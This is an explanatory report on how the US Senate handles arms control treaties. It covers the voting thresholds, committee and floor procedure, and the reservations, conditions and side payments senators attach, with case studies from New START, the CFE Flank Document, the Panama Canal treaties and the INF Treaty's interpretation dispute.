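# Conditions, side payments and deal-making in Senate arms control ratifications

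## How an arms control treaty gets through the Senate

An arms control treaty is an agreement between governments to limit, reduce or ban a class of weapon. In the United States, the President negotiates and signs such treaties, but a signature alone does not bind the country. Article II of the Constitution lets the President make a treaty only with the advice and consent of the Senate, "provided two thirds of the Senators present concur". A president's own party has rarely held two-thirds of the seats. Presidents who wanted to ban nuclear tests or cap missile numbers have therefore had to win over senators who were initially doubtful, many of whom wanted something in return.

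*Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2020), a catalogue by Congress's research arm, the Congressional Research Service, points out that the President ratifies treaties, not the Senate, as newspapers often write. Senators pass a resolution of ratification, which gives their consent and contains any requirements they attach to it. The President then ratifies the treaty by signing a separate document, and may decide not to.

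### Two thresholds

Senate Rule XXX, which governs treaties, requires a two-thirds majority for the final vote and a simple majority for almost every vote before it. The Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026) lists only one exception among the earlier votes. A motion to postpone a treaty indefinitely also needs two-thirds, because it would dispose of the treaty permanently.

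With all 100 senators present, 51 can add a condition to a treaty and 34 can block it. Consent requires at least two yes votes for every no vote. Absences lower the number of yes votes needed. When the Senate voted on New START, the 2010 nuclear treaty with Russia, three senators were absent, so the treaty needed 65 votes instead of 67.

The gap between the thresholds gives the doubters their leverage. Suppose 60 senators like a treaty as it stands and 40 do not. The 60 can vote down any condition, but they need seven of the 40 to approve the treaty. Often the easiest way to win those seven is to vote for a condition they want.

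The low threshold for changes also carries a risk, since 51 senators could adopt a killer amendment, meaning a change that would force renegotiation with the other party and so probably end the treaty. A treaty within reach of two-thirds normally has enough friends to defeat one. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, in *New START to the Floor!* (2010), noted that the Senate had never amended the text of an arms control treaty. (The Center is an advocacy group and wanted New START to pass.)

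### From signature to the committee

After a treaty is signed, the Secretary of State sends the White House a detailed analysis, and the President decides when to send the treaty to the Senate. Months can pass before he does, as often for bureaucratic reasons as for political ones, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Treaties and Other International Agreements* (2001).

A president may also prefer to avoid the Senate's two-thirds vote. A 1961 statute limits this option by barring the government from committing the country to reduce its armaments except by treaty or with further legislation. Richard Nixon used legislation, which needs only simple majorities in both houses, for the 1972 SALT I Interim Agreement, a freeze on missile launchers. Senators have since repeatedly declared that they will consider militarily significant limits only as treaties. In 1996 the Clinton administration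 planned not to seek the Senate's consent to the Flank Agreement, which adjusted limits on Russian equipment under an earlier treaty on conventional forces in Europe. Senate leaders linked the agreement to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which Clinton badly wanted, and he submitted the Flank Agreement to the Senate in April 1997.

The Senate sends each treaty to the Foreign Relations Committee, which has had sole jurisdiction over treaties since 1816. The Armed Services and Intelligence Committees often hold their own hearings but cannot send a resolution of ratification to the floor. Most treaties get a short hearing with a few State Department witnesses, though the Chemical Weapons Convention got 14 days of hearings. The committee then holds a markup, a meeting at which members amend the draft resolution and vote on whether to report it to the full Senate.

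The committee chair ordinarily decides when to hold both, in consultation with the senior member of the other party. There is no deadline, and a treaty does not lapse while it waits. The Genocide Convention stayed on the committee's calendar from 1949 to 1986. SALT II, a 1979 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, stayed there until 2000, when the Senate sent it back to the President without ever voting on it.

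A chair can use that control to hold up a treaty that almost nobody opposes, in pursuit of something unrelated. START II, which would have cut American and Russian long-range warheads, had few opponents. Even so, the committee put off its vote for most of 1995 while its chairman, Jesse Helms of North Carolina, and the Clinton administration fought over the reorganization of the State Department. The committee then approved the treaty 18 to 0, and the Senate followed in January 1996 by 87 to 4. The full Senate can take a treaty away from the committee, as it did with the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, but in that case only after long negotiations between the White House and key senators.

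### On the floor

After a one-day wait, the majority leader can move that the Senate go into executive session, its mode for treaties and nominations, to take up a particular treaty. Senators cannot debate the motion, so they cannot filibuster it, and it needs only a simple majority to pass. The motion on New START passed 66–32 on 15 December 2010.

From this point any single senator can slow the treaty down. The full procedure calls for a clerk to read the entire treaty aloud. Senators may then propose amendments to its text, and must wait another day before they turn to the resolution of ratification. They usually skip most of these steps by unanimous consent, which fails if one senator objects. Jim DeMint of South Carolina threatened to insist on a reading of New START and its 356 pages of text and supporting papers, but the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reported that he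 backed off the same day.

Cloture is the formal way to end a debate. It takes three-fifths of all sitting senators, normally 60, and leaves at most 30 more hours for the treaty, the resolution and every amendment. In 1992, with adjournment close, Majority Leader George Mitchell won cloture by 87 to 6 on START I, the first treaty to cut long-range nuclear weapons. Two days later the Senate gave its consent by 93 to 6, according to the U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Vote 102nd Congress* (1992). The cloture vote on New START was 67 to 28, according to Isaacs and Reif's running account of the debate. Since cloture normally takes 60 votes and consent 67, a treaty with the votes for consent should always have the votes to end debate, though opponents can still use up days.

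Time matters most at the end of a Congress, the two-year term between elections, because under Rule XXX all proceedings on a treaty end with the Congress. A treaty that the committee has reported but the Senate has not finished with goes back to the committee, which must report it again, perhaps under a new chair and to a Senate with different members. The committee reported the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1996, but the convention's supporters were unsure they had enough votes and postponed the vote. The next year, there were new hearings and another round of bargaining.

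Party leaders negotiate a unanimous consent agreement more often than they resort to cloture. The agreement sets the time for debate and the amendments that are in order. The U.S. Senate's *Executive Calendar* (1963) shows that one agreement, made in September 1963 during the debate on the first nuclear test ban, allowed an hour for each amendment. A single objection can block an agreement, so every senator has some say over its terms, which need not concern the treaty. For example, Majority Leader Harry Reid's request for the final vote on New START also arranged the confirmation of five federal judges, as the Congressional Record's *Treaty with Russia on Measures for Further Reduction and Limitation* (2010) shows.

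A scheduled treaty vote can be hard to postpone. In October 1999, leading Democrats and Republicans tried to put off the vote on the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, probably until 2001. According to the USIS Washington File's *Senate Rejects Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1999), a government news report, the effort failed on the day of the vote, and the treaty was defeated. The Arms Control Association, in *Senate Rejects Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty; Clinton Vows to Continue Moratorium*, called this the Senate's first defeat of a security-related treaty since the Treaty of Versailles. Defeats are rare partly because leaders seldom bring a losing treaty to a vote, so it stays in committee.

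Floor debate takes up little of the total time. The Senate spent nine days on the INF Treaty of 1987, which banned a class of missiles, and two days each on START II and the Chemical Weapons Convention. By then, the convention had been open for signature for more than four years.

### After the vote

After the Senate consents, the President signs an instrument of ratification. The United States then exchanges instruments with the other country or, for a treaty with many parties, deposits its own at an agreed place. Only then can the treaty enter into force. The 1963 test ban took about two months to go from signature to deposit. According to Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)*, it was signed on 5 August, the Senate consented on 24 September, President Kennedy ratified it on 7 October, and the instrument was deposited on 10 October. The Russian parliament did not approve START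 II until April 2000, and that treaty never entered into force.

When senators consent to a treaty, they can require the President to do something before he completes the last step of ratification. Their resolution on the Flank Agreement barred Clinton from depositing the American instrument of ratification until he certified that he would submit to the Senate a document naming the states that would take the Soviet Union's place in the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. Some senators wanted the chance to vote that document down. Many Democrats objected that the demand had nothing to do with the Flank Agreement, but they did not have the votes to remove it.

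### Conditions and side payments

A condition is a requirement in the resolution of ratification that binds the President, usually to certify, report, consult or refrain from doing something. The plural "conditions" often also covers reservations, understandings and declarations, which differ in legal effect. A side payment is something of value outside the treaty's terms, such as weapons funding or the reform of an agency, that a president gives to win consent. A single bargain can meet both definitions, for example when the resolution binds the President to a promise of weapons funding.

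Some bargains involve only a condition or only a side payment. The INF resolution required the President to certify that Washington and Moscow shared a particular understanding of which missiles the treaty covered. That was only a condition, because it concerned the treaty itself. The State Department reorganization at issue in 1995 would have been only a side payment, because START II had no terms on how the United States runs its diplomacy. A promise can also be neither. In 1963 senators voted down a reservation stating that the test ban did not restrict the use of nuclear weapons in war, but their leaders insisted that Kennedy give them the same assurance in writing.

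New START has the clearest examples of conditions that were also side payments. Before the treaty could enter into force, the President had to certify that he intended to modernize or replace the bombers, missiles and submarines that carry American nuclear weapons. He also had to certify that he would speed up the design of two buildings for nuclear weapons work, one for chemistry and metallurgy research and one for processing uranium, and then request full funding for them. The treaty itself required none of this. Another condition covered the Section 1251 plan, the ten-year nuclear spending plan that Congress had required alongside the treaty. If Congress voted less money than the plan called for, the President had 60 days to report how he proposed to make up the shortfall and whether staying in the treaty was still in the national interest.

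A condition appeals to a doubtful senator because it is public, binds the President and must be met before the treaty takes effect, while a spoken promise of money depends on the goodwill of whoever made it. But a condition cannot guarantee the money, because the President can certify what he intends and request the funds, but only Congress can appropriate them.

### The main treaties and their votes

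The last column of the table gives two-thirds of the senators present, rounded up.

| Treaty | What it limits | Year of vote | Yes–no | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty | Bans nuclear explosions in the air, under water and in space | 1963 | 80–19 | 66 |
| ABM Treaty | Holds the US and the Soviet Union to two missile defence areas each | 1972 | 88–2 | 60 |
| INF Treaty | Bans US and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | 1988 | 93–5 | 66 |
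| Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) Treaty | Sets equal ceilings on major weapons for NATO and the former Warsaw Pact | 1991 | 90–4 | 63 |
| START I | Reduces US and ex-Soviet long-range nuclear weapons | 1992 | 93–6 | 66 |
| START II | Would have cut each side to 3,500 deployed long-range warheads | 1996 | 87–4 | 61 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Bans chemical weapons and requires the destruction of plants that make them | 1997 | 74–26 | 67 |
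| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty | Bans all nuclear explosions | 1999 | 48–51 (rejected) | 67 |
| Moscow Treaty | Cuts each side to between 1,700 and 2,200 long-range warheads | 2003 | 95–0 | 64 |
| New START | Caps each side at 1,550 warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers | 2010 | 71–26 | 65 |

The counts given here for the ABM Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention are the commonly cited figures and do not come from a roll call. The 2001 Congressional Research Service study lists the ABM Treaty vote as 83–17, which looks like a mistake. It lists the same count for a seabed weapons treaty from the same year, but *92nd Congress > Senate > Vote 460* in Voteview, an academic database of roll calls, lists the seabed vote as 83–0.

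New START passed the two-thirds threshold by six votes and the Chemical Weapons Convention by seven, while the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty fell 19 short. The 1963 treaty had 14 votes to spare, according to Voteview's *Key Vote 88th Congress > Senate > Vote 133*. All the others had at least 26, and no senator voted against the Moscow Treaty, according to Senate Democrats' *Senate Roll Call Vote #00043*. Some treaties that passed by wide margins still faced delays or conditions. Only four senators voted against START II, but the vote came after a year of delay over the State Department. Only five voted against the INF Treaty, after the Senate had attached a condition on treaty interpretation that Ronald Reagan protested and then accepted.

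## Reservations, understandings, declarations and binding conditions

A senator can write a demand into a resolution of ratification as a reservation, an understanding, a declaration or a condition, or try to amend the treaty itself. The choice determines whether the other country, the President or nobody has to act on the demand.

### What each form does

A reservation changes the legal obligations of the United States but not the treaty's text. The Congressional Research Service's *Reservations, Understandings, Declarations, and Other Conditions to Treaties* (2022) gives the example of a treaty restricting incendiary weapons. The Senate consented to it but reserved the right to use those weapons where they would minimize civilian casualties. Because a reservation alters the deal, the President has to notify the other party, which can accept it or object.

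If the President leaves out a reservation, the United States may lose the benefit of it. Buys (2016), in *Conditions in U.S. Treaty Practice*, describes a similar omission in *New York Indians v. United States*, an 1898 Supreme Court case. The Senate had consented to a treaty on condition that certain tribes freely accept it, but the President left this condition out of his proclamation. When the government later tried to rely on the condition, the Court held that it was not part of the treaty because the other parties had no notice of it.

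An understanding states how the United States interprets a provision, without changing the obligation. The President normally sends it to the other party, which does not have to agree. Domestically, it commits the President to that interpretation, and courts tend to follow it. Federal courts have applied an American understanding of "torture" that is narrower than the definition in the Convention against Torture, and none has been willing to examine whether it is valid.

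A declaration states the Senate's position or policy on a matter the treaty raises. It requires nothing of the other party, and the President does not always pass it on to them. In 1976 the State Department withheld a Senate declaration on a friendship treaty with Spain because it encouraged "free institutions" there and was certain to offend the Spanish government. After senators protested, the Department attached the declaration to the American instrument of ratification as an annex. The Senate can usually only protest when a declaration is neglected, unless it has specified that the declaration binds the President.

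A condition in the narrow sense binds only the President. The other party to the treaty does not have to agree to it and often does not need to know about it. Senators can enforce a condition more easily if the President must meet it before ratification than if it applies later.

In 1979 the Foreign Relations Committee tried to remove any doubt about these effects while it was considering SALT II. Eugene Rostow, a former dean of Yale Law School, had testified that a reservation "has the same effect as a letter from my mother". The committee responded by sorting its proposed conditions into those the Soviet Union did not need to be told about, those it had to be formally notified of, and those it had to agree to explicitly. According to the Congressional Research Service, Secretary of State Cyrus Vance assured the committee that all of them would bind the President equally. The Senate later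 used the same categories for the INF Treaty.

### Why the label does not settle the legal effect

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines a reservation as any unilateral statement, "however phrased or named", that purports to exclude or modify the legal effect of a treaty's provisions. Another government can therefore decide that an American "understanding" changes the treaty's legal effect and respond to it as a reservation. The United States has not ratified the Vienna Convention but treats most of it as customary law.

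The United States and the United Nations have had a dispute of this kind for decades. When Congress approved the 1947 agreement on the UN headquarters in New York, it added a statement that nothing in the agreement weakened American control over which foreigners could enter the rest of the country. The UN did not comment. In 1953 Washington cited the statement when it refused visas to representatives of two organizations, and the UN replied that the statement did not bind it. They never resolved the question, which came up again in 2014 when the United States refused a visa to Iran's UN ambassador.

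A misleading label can also hurt the United States. Buys points out that a president might obey an instruction not to send a "declaration" abroad, and an international tribunal might later decide that it was really a reservation. The United States could then be in breach of an obligation it thought it had avoided.

The term "understanding" is largely American. Buys looked at 91 treaties with more than 150 parties each and found conditions with that label on only 18. The United States had attached an understanding to ten of those 18.

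### Treaties with one partner and treaties with many

A reservation to a bilateral treaty is a counter-offer, so if the other country rejects it, there is no agreement on those terms. The Congressional Research Service sees little legal difference between a reservation to a bilateral treaty and an amendment to its text, although a foreign government may find a reservation politically easier to accept.

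A treaty with many parties can usually stay in force despite a disagreement over a reservation. Each country responds separately, and silence for a year counts as acceptance. An objection does not normally keep the treaty from taking effect between the country that objects and the country that made the reservation. When the United States joined the Genocide Convention, it reserved the right to decide case by case whether the International Court of Justice could hear disputes involving it. Mexico and the Netherlands objected. Mexico still regarded the United States as a party, but the Netherlands did not, and the convention remained in force.

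This flexibility has limits. If a treaty's purpose depends on every party performing all of it, a reservation needs every party's acceptance. Arms control treaties seem to fit that rule, because each side's cuts depend on the other's. Other treaties, such as the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, prohibit reservations outright. The Foreign Relations Committee dislikes such clauses, but the United States has joined 59 treaties that contain them, by Buys's count.

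Reservations have not been rarer on bilateral treaties, despite the stricter rule for them. In a study cited by Buys, the political scientists David Auerswald and Forrest Maltzman examined 796 American treaties from 1947 to 2000 and found reservations more often on the bilateral ones, which they attributed to the lower stakes. Their sample extends well beyond arms control, so it is weak evidence of how Moscow would have received a reservation to a missile treaty.

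### The New START resolution

The Senate's resolution on New START has 14 conditions, three understandings and 12 declarations, but no reservations. Each group has its own part of the resolution, with its own opening formula.

The conditions are "binding upon the President". Some had to be met before the treaty could enter into force, and others, such as an annual report on Russian compliance, apply for as long as it lasts.

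The understandings had to go into the instrument of ratification, so Russia received them. One stated that the treaty's preamble "does not impose a legal obligation on the Parties". The preamble mentions a link between offensive and defensive weapons, which some senators feared Russia would use to argue against American missile defences. The understanding addressed that fear without changing any of the treaty's articles.

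The declarations "express the intent of the Senate". In one of them, "the Senate expects" the executive branch to offer briefings on missile defence at least twice a year. This wording expresses what senators want but does not oblige anyone to provide it.

The headings do not separate the provisions cleanly. One binding condition contains several paragraphs that only give "the sense of the Senate", the usual wording for an opinion. Another requires the President to send Russia a message about missile defence, so a demand on the President also reached the Russian government.

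### Softening a demand

Suppose a senator wants to make sure that New START does not restrict American missile defences. The treaty contained one such restriction, which barred both sides from converting launchers for long-range missiles to hold missile defence interceptors, or the reverse. The table shows five ways to write the demand. The amendment and the reservation are hypothetical, while the other three versions summarize provisions in the resolution, as printed in the Congressional Record. The drawbacks and benefits are inferences from how each form works.

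| Form | The demand | Cost to the President | Gain for the senator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amendment | Delete the ban on converting launchers | He must reopen negotiations and may lose the treaty | Freedom to convert launchers if Russia agrees, and probably no treaty if it refuses |
| Reservation | The United States does not accept the ban | He needs Russia's agreement, and Russia may want something in return | The same freedom, though Russia would probably gain it too |
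| Understanding | The ban is the treaty's only limit on missile defence deployments, and any new limit needs the Senate's consent | He must notify Russia and cannot agree to new limits on his own | A reading on the record and a vote on any later change |
| Condition | The President certifies that the United States will keep improving and deploying missile defences, and tells Russia so | He makes a public commitment that may irritate Moscow | A presidential promise before the treaty takes effect |
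| Declaration | Further limits on missile defence are not in the national interest | Almost nothing | Words to cite in later debates |

Drafters mostly rescue a treaty from a killer amendment by requiring action from the President instead of the other country. Several senators objected that New START left out Russia's short-range nuclear weapons. Mike Enzi of Wyoming put Russia's advantage in them at ten to one. An amendment that made the treaty depend on cuts in those weapons would have forced a renegotiation with Russia. The resolution instead required the President to certify that he would seek talks on the weapons within a year of the treaty's entry into force, and then to report annually on why there was no agreement yet, which he could do even if Russia refused to talk.

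That is much less than the original demand, and not every senator will accept it. Enzi rejected the argument that amending the treaty would kill it. He complained that the Senate had accepted only two amendments to the resolution, and he voted no.

### The DeConcini condition

Even a demand that does not change a treaty's text can endanger the treaty if it offends the other country. In 1978 the Senate considered two treaties to hand over the Panama Canal to Panama. One, the Neutrality Treaty, gave the United States a permanent right to protect the canal's neutrality. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The 1978 Panama Canal Treaties*, the Senate rejected 77 amendments, most of which would have made the treaty unacceptable to Panama. It then approved the treaty on 16 March by 68 to 32, one vote more than necessary.

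To win Senate approval of the Panama Canal neutrality treaty, President Carter had accepted a condition from Dennis DeConcini, a first-term Democrat from Arizona. It allowed the United States to use military force in Panama to reopen the canal if anyone closed it or interfered with its operation, with or without Panama's consent. The Senate called this a condition, but it concerned Panama's territory more than the President's duties, and many people called it a reservation.

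Panamanians saw it as a licence to invade. The State Department's *Transcript of a Telephone Conversation Between President Carter and General Torrijos* records that after the vote Panama's leader, Omar Torrijos, wanted "formulas to compensate for the language" of DeConcini's speech on the Senate floor. Carter replied that his own public statement, a letter to Torrijos and a statement by Senator Frank Church already did so. These were not enough, and before the vote on the other treaty in April, Senate leaders worked out a reservation stating that the right to keep the canal open was not a right to intervene in Panama's internal affairs. Panama accepted this, and the second treaty passed, again by 68 to 32.

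When the two countries exchanged instruments of ratification that June, Panama added three paragraphs of its own. One recorded its understanding that any action to reopen the canal would follow the principles of mutual respect and cooperation. Charles Breecher, a witness at a Senate hearing in 1983, argued that Panama had really made a counter-reservation that would nullify DeConcini's condition. Since the United States had never accepted it, he said, the two countries had not agreed to the same text and the treaties had never taken effect. Robert Dalton, a State Department treaty lawyer, answered that Panama's paragraphs did not exclude or modify anything the Senate had approved.

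Dalton's view prevailed in practice, and the treaties had by then been operating since October 1979. But the Congressional Research Service notes that the executive branch decides whether a foreign statement changes a treaty enough to send it back to the Senate. An administration that badly wants a treaty has a reason to decide that the change is too small to require this.

### The CFE Flank Document

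In May 1997 the Senate used its consent to the Flank Document to gain control over changes to the ABM Treaty. Condition 9 of the resolution required President Clinton to certify that he would seek the Senate's consent to any agreement that added parties to the ABM Treaty or changed its geographic scope. His administration had negotiated a memorandum making Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine parties alongside Russia, and considered the Senate's consent to it unnecessary.

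Senator Carl Levin of Michigan called the condition "probably unconstitutional" (Congressional Record, 1997). He quoted the *Restatement*, an influential summary of American foreign relations law, under which a condition has no effect if it is unrelated to the treaty and invades the President's constitutional powers. Levin also argued that if new parties to the ABM Treaty needed the Senate's consent, this would cast doubt on all 35 agreements with the Soviet Union that the United States had continued with Ukraine without a Senate vote.

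Majority Leader Trent Lott replied that the Senate had consented to the ABM Treaty as a deal between two countries. Later in the same debate, he said that with more parties, countries with fewer rights and obligations than the United States could block changes that Washington wanted (Congressional Record 1997). Filibusters and veto threats had defeated earlier attempts to settle the matter by legislation. The Senate had set a precedent nine years earlier, when it used the INF resolution to deal with a dispute over the ABM Treaty. Levin's point about the other agreements is hard to answer, but Lott had picked a vehicle that Clinton could not easily refuse, because the countries involved were applying the Flank Document provisionally and that arrangement ran out on 15 May.

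The Senate approved the resolution unanimously on 14 May, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Adoption of CFE Flank Document* (1997). Clinton signed the certification the same day. In the text released by the White House (1997), he promised to submit the ABM changes that condition 9 covered. Another condition required the United States and its 15 NATO allies to state that the Flank Document gave no country the right to station forces on another's territory without consent, and Clinton reported that they had done so. They had issued the statement on 8 May, before the Senate voted, so the condition had produced its result while it was still a draft.

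Condition 9 had a lasting effect. The Arms Control Association reports that the administration planned to submit the ABM memorandum after Russia ratified START II. Russia's parliament approved START II in 2000, but Clinton never sent the memorandum to the Senate, and it never entered into force. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002.

### What happens if a president objects or disobeys

Clinton complied with the Flank conditions but did not concede that the Senate could impose them. In a separate message, also released by the White House (1997), he objected to seven conditions that "purport to direct" powers that belong only to the President. His clearest example was condition 3, which limited what American diplomats could do in talks between Russia and its neighbours. He said he would still carry out the conditions, "without prejudice to my Constitutional authorities".

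A president who complies with a Senate condition "without prejudice" does not concede that he has to comply. He can keep the treaty without giving the Senate a precedent, and he leaves open the option of not complying later. Clinton did give the certification that the Senate wanted.

Legal scholars disagree about how far conditions bind a president who ratifies a treaty. Buys cites Louis Henkin, who held that if the Senate makes its consent conditional, the treaty can take effect only on that condition. Stefan Riesenfeld and Frederick Abbott argued that the Senate has no power to attach certain kinds of binding condition, since it can consent to treaties but cannot make domestic law alone. Buys would treat reservations as binding and give presidents more latitude on other kinds of condition.

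The courts may never decide the question. Buys suggests that the Senate could sue a president who departed from its reading of a treaty, but judges might refuse the case as a political question, one for the elected branches to settle. In 1979 the Supreme Court threw out a suit by members of Congress over Carter's decision to end a defence treaty with Taiwan. The Senate also cannot simply withdraw its consent once a treaty is in force.

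The Senate's best protection is therefore to require that its conditions be met before ratification, while the President still needs something from it. Afterwards, senators can hold hearings, delay nominations, join the House in withholding money, or demand more for the next treaty. The Senate took the last of these steps in the Flank resolution. Justice Department lawyers had relied partly on the INF condition on treaty interpretation to argue that simple majorities in both houses could approve changes to a treaty, and the Senate added a condition ruling out that reading.

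## The INF Treaty and the Senate's rule on treaty interpretation

The Senate first attached its condition on treaty interpretation to the INF Treaty in 1988, and later tightened it in the Flank resolution. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had signed the INF Treaty the previous December. It required the two countries to destroy some 2,611 missiles, and few senators doubted a president with Reagan's hawkish record. The House endorsed the treaty in a symbolic vote of 393 to 7, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988). Because of a dispute over the ABM Treaty, Reagan still had to accept the Senate's condition, which he disliked.

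### The reinterpretation of the ABM Treaty

In March 1983 Reagan proposed a national defence against nuclear missiles. His programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) or "Star Wars", conflicted with the ABM Treaty, which barred the United States and the Soviet Union from developing, testing or deploying missile defences at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers. The ban covered development and testing because a country that had tested a full system might deploy it quickly and in secret.

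In October 1985 Reagan's national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, announced on a Sunday talk show that the ABM Treaty allowed the development and testing of defences based on new technologies, a view that became known as the broad interpretation. The State Department's Legal Adviser, Abraham Sofaer, argued that the secret negotiating record (the American government's papers from the talks) showed that the Soviet Union had never agreed to a wider ban. He also argued that the Nixon administration's testimony to the Senate in 1972 supported the broad interpretation.

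Sam Nunn of Georgia, the Democratic chairman of the Armed Services Committee, disputed both claims. In speeches in March and May 1987 he argued that the negotiating record, the 1972 hearings and debates, and both countries' later behaviour all supported the narrow interpretation, under which the ban covered new technologies too. Sofaer partly retreated, writing to Nunn that his 1985 analysis "did not provide a complete portrayal" of the Senate's proceedings and blaming young lawyers on his staff. Richard Nixon said in 1988 that his administration had presented the narrow interpretation to the Senate.

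Much of this account comes from *The Treaty Power* (1989) by Joseph Biden, the Democratic senator from Delaware who sponsored the INF condition, and John Ritch, who worked for the Foreign Relations Committee, so it is hardly neutral. The Heritage Foundation's *Reviewing the U.S.-Soviet INF Treaty*, a conservative paper from January 1988, argued that the Senate had rushed its 1972 hearings and paid little or no attention to future systems such as SDI. That is a fair reason to doubt how carefully senators considered the point, but it does not rebut Nixon's account of what his officials told them.

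In September 1987, while lawyers still disagreed about the ABM Treaty's meaning, the Senate voted to hold Reagan to the narrow interpretation in an amendment to the annual defence bill (Los Angeles Times, 1987). The version that became law blocked any SDI test that only the broad interpretation would have permitted. Reagan therefore could not put his reinterpretation into practice even before the INF Treaty reached the Senate.

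### Does a president have to keep to what the Senate was told?

As the factual case weakened, Sofaer relied more on a constitutional argument. He testified that the Senate consents to the treaty itself, "irrespective of the explanations" that officials give. In March 1988 the White House Counsel, Arthur Culvahouse, put the position more carefully in a letter to the Foreign Relations Committee. He wrote that a president was bound by an interpretation only if the Senate had "generally understood" it, "clearly intended" it and "relied upon" it when consenting.

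Biden and Ritch replied that almost no interpretation could pass all three tests. They asked how many senators would have to speak before the Senate "generally understood" something, and how anyone could prove what the Senate intended unless it had written a formal condition. Their best point was that senators seldom discuss what they all agree on, so a later president would find the least controversial parts of a treaty the easiest to reinterpret.

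The administration's main counterargument was that the United States and the Soviet Union could end up following different versions of the same treaty. If an official described a provision too strictly to the Senate, American law might hold the United States to that description while the Soviet Union followed a looser one. This could happen, but Biden and Ritch noted that Sofaer and his allies never produced a real example. In the ABM Treaty dispute, Washington wanted the looser interpretation even though Moscow accepted the strict one.

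### The negotiating record and the pause

The Senate normally relies on officials' testimony to learn what a treaty means. A group of senators had been observing arms talks with the Soviet Union since 1985, but the Senate still did not have the full negotiating record. If a president could later use that record to override testimony, senators had reason to read it first. They demanded it for the INF Treaty, and the administration supplied 31 bound volumes.

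Some senators demanded the negotiating record mainly to show how cumbersome ratification would become under Sofaer's theory. A senator writing in The New York Review of Books warned that the INF Treaty would fail unless his colleagues agreed not to treat the record as a valid basis for determining the treaty's meaning. The Foreign Relations Committee also opposed routine requests for the record, since negotiators would be less candid if they expected the Senate to read everything. It preferred Biden's condition, which would make the testimony count in interpreting the treaty. The committee adopted the condition by 12 to 7 and approved the treaty by 17 to 2.

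Majority Leader Robert Byrd had planned to open the treaty's floor debate on 9 May, but he postponed it after David Boren of Oklahoma, who chaired the Intelligence Committee, listed four unresolved problems. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Key Senate Democrats Want 4 INF Pact Issues Clarified Before Ratification Vote*, these were the definition of a weapons delivery vehicle, the verification of a ban on "futuristic" weapons, the rights of inspectors, and money for new surveillance satellites. The committee's senior Republican, William Cohen of Maine, also wanted to wait until the inspection dispute was settled, so the delay had support from both parties.

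The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, a longer-range missile that was made in the same factory and looked very similar. American officials worried that the Soviet Union could ship SS-20s out in SS-25 canisters. Soviet experts were also interpreting the inspectors' rights more narrowly than the Americans did.

As in the ABM dispute, the question about futuristic weapons was whether the INF Treaty covered technologies that did not yet exist. Nunn wanted both governments to sign a side agreement confirming that it did.

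Secretary of State George Shultz took the inspection dispute to Geneva, where he and Soviet foreign minister Eduard Shevardnadze agreed that American inspectors could X-ray the larger canisters. The Los Angeles Times' *Way Clear for Final Senate Debate on INF Pact* reported that Byrd agreed to proceed on 16 May, after three committees had recommended it in writing. The Senate's final resolution required the President to obtain Soviet agreement that certain agreements on the treaty's definitions and meanings had the same force as the treaty. In the Congressional Record (1988) for 6 June, one senator said the Senate's questions had made the treaty better, which seems right at least for the canisters.

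The pause lasted only about a week, but Reagan was due to meet Gorbachev in Moscow on 29 May and wanted to exchange the instruments of ratification there.

### What the conservative opponents asked for

A small group of conservatives, led by Jesse Helms, tried to change the treaty or delay its effect. The Senate tabled most of their proposals, killing them by simple majority without voting on them directly. The table shows the main attempts, with vote counts from Voteview except the one for Ernest Hollings's amendment, which comes from the Los Angeles Times' *Conservatives Rebuffed in Senate as Bid to Amend INF Treaty Text Fails*.

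| Senator | Demand | Votes against–for |
|---|---|---|
| Helms (R-North Carolina) | Declare the treaty invalid because no Soviet government official had signed it | 91–6 |
| Steve Symms (R-Idaho) | Delay the treaty until the President certified Soviet compliance with the ABM Treaty | 85–11 |
| Symms | The same for the 1963 test ban | 87–10 |
| Symms | The same for treaties on biological and chemical weapons | 86–11 |
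| Symms | The same for the unratified SALT II | 89–8 |
| Gordon Humphrey (R-New Hampshire) | Delay the treaty until the President certified that NATO had supplies for a 15-day conventional defence of Europe | 73–8 |
| Helms | Delay ratification until the President certified that Soviet SS-20 figures were accurate | 81–13 |
| Malcolm Wallop (R-Wyoming) | Ban other missile stages that resembled those of intermediate-range missiles or could replace them | 68–26 |
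| Helms | Allow withdrawal if either side gave false information | 89–9 |
| Hollings (D-South Carolina) | Exempt cruise missiles with conventional warheads | 69–28 |

Some of these demands raised substantive issues. Wallop's addressed the resemblance between missiles that had delayed the treaty in May. Hollings argued that giving up conventional cruise missiles would increase the Warsaw Pact's advantage in Europe, but Soviet negotiators had strongly opposed exempting those missiles, so his amendment would have reopened the central bargain.

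None of the proposals won a third of the votes. Richard Lugar, an Indiana Republican, moved to table Symms's proposals. On 25 May Helms conceded, "I am licked". The opponents could still use up time, which mattered because the summit was so close.

### The vote on the condition

The main contest was among senators who supported the treaty, over Biden's condition on how to interpret it. The condition required the United States to follow the "common understanding" that the President and the Senate shared when the Senate consented. That understanding rested first on the text of the treaty and the resolution, and second on what the President and his representatives had authoritatively told the Senate about the text's meaning and legal effect. A president who wanted a different interpretation would need either a statute or the Senate's consent to a new treaty or protocol.

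Both sides cared most about a phrase stating that the condition was "based on the Treaty Clauses of the Constitution". Without it, the rule might have looked like a requirement for the INF Treaty alone. Since the Senate had attached no such requirement to the ABM Treaty in 1972, the administration could have argued that it was free to reinterpret that treaty. In negotiations over a compromise, the White House and its allies tried to delete the reference to the Constitution, add language on international law and insert Culvahouse's three tests. A draft Byrd offered on 25 May omitted the reference, but the text the Senate adopted included it.

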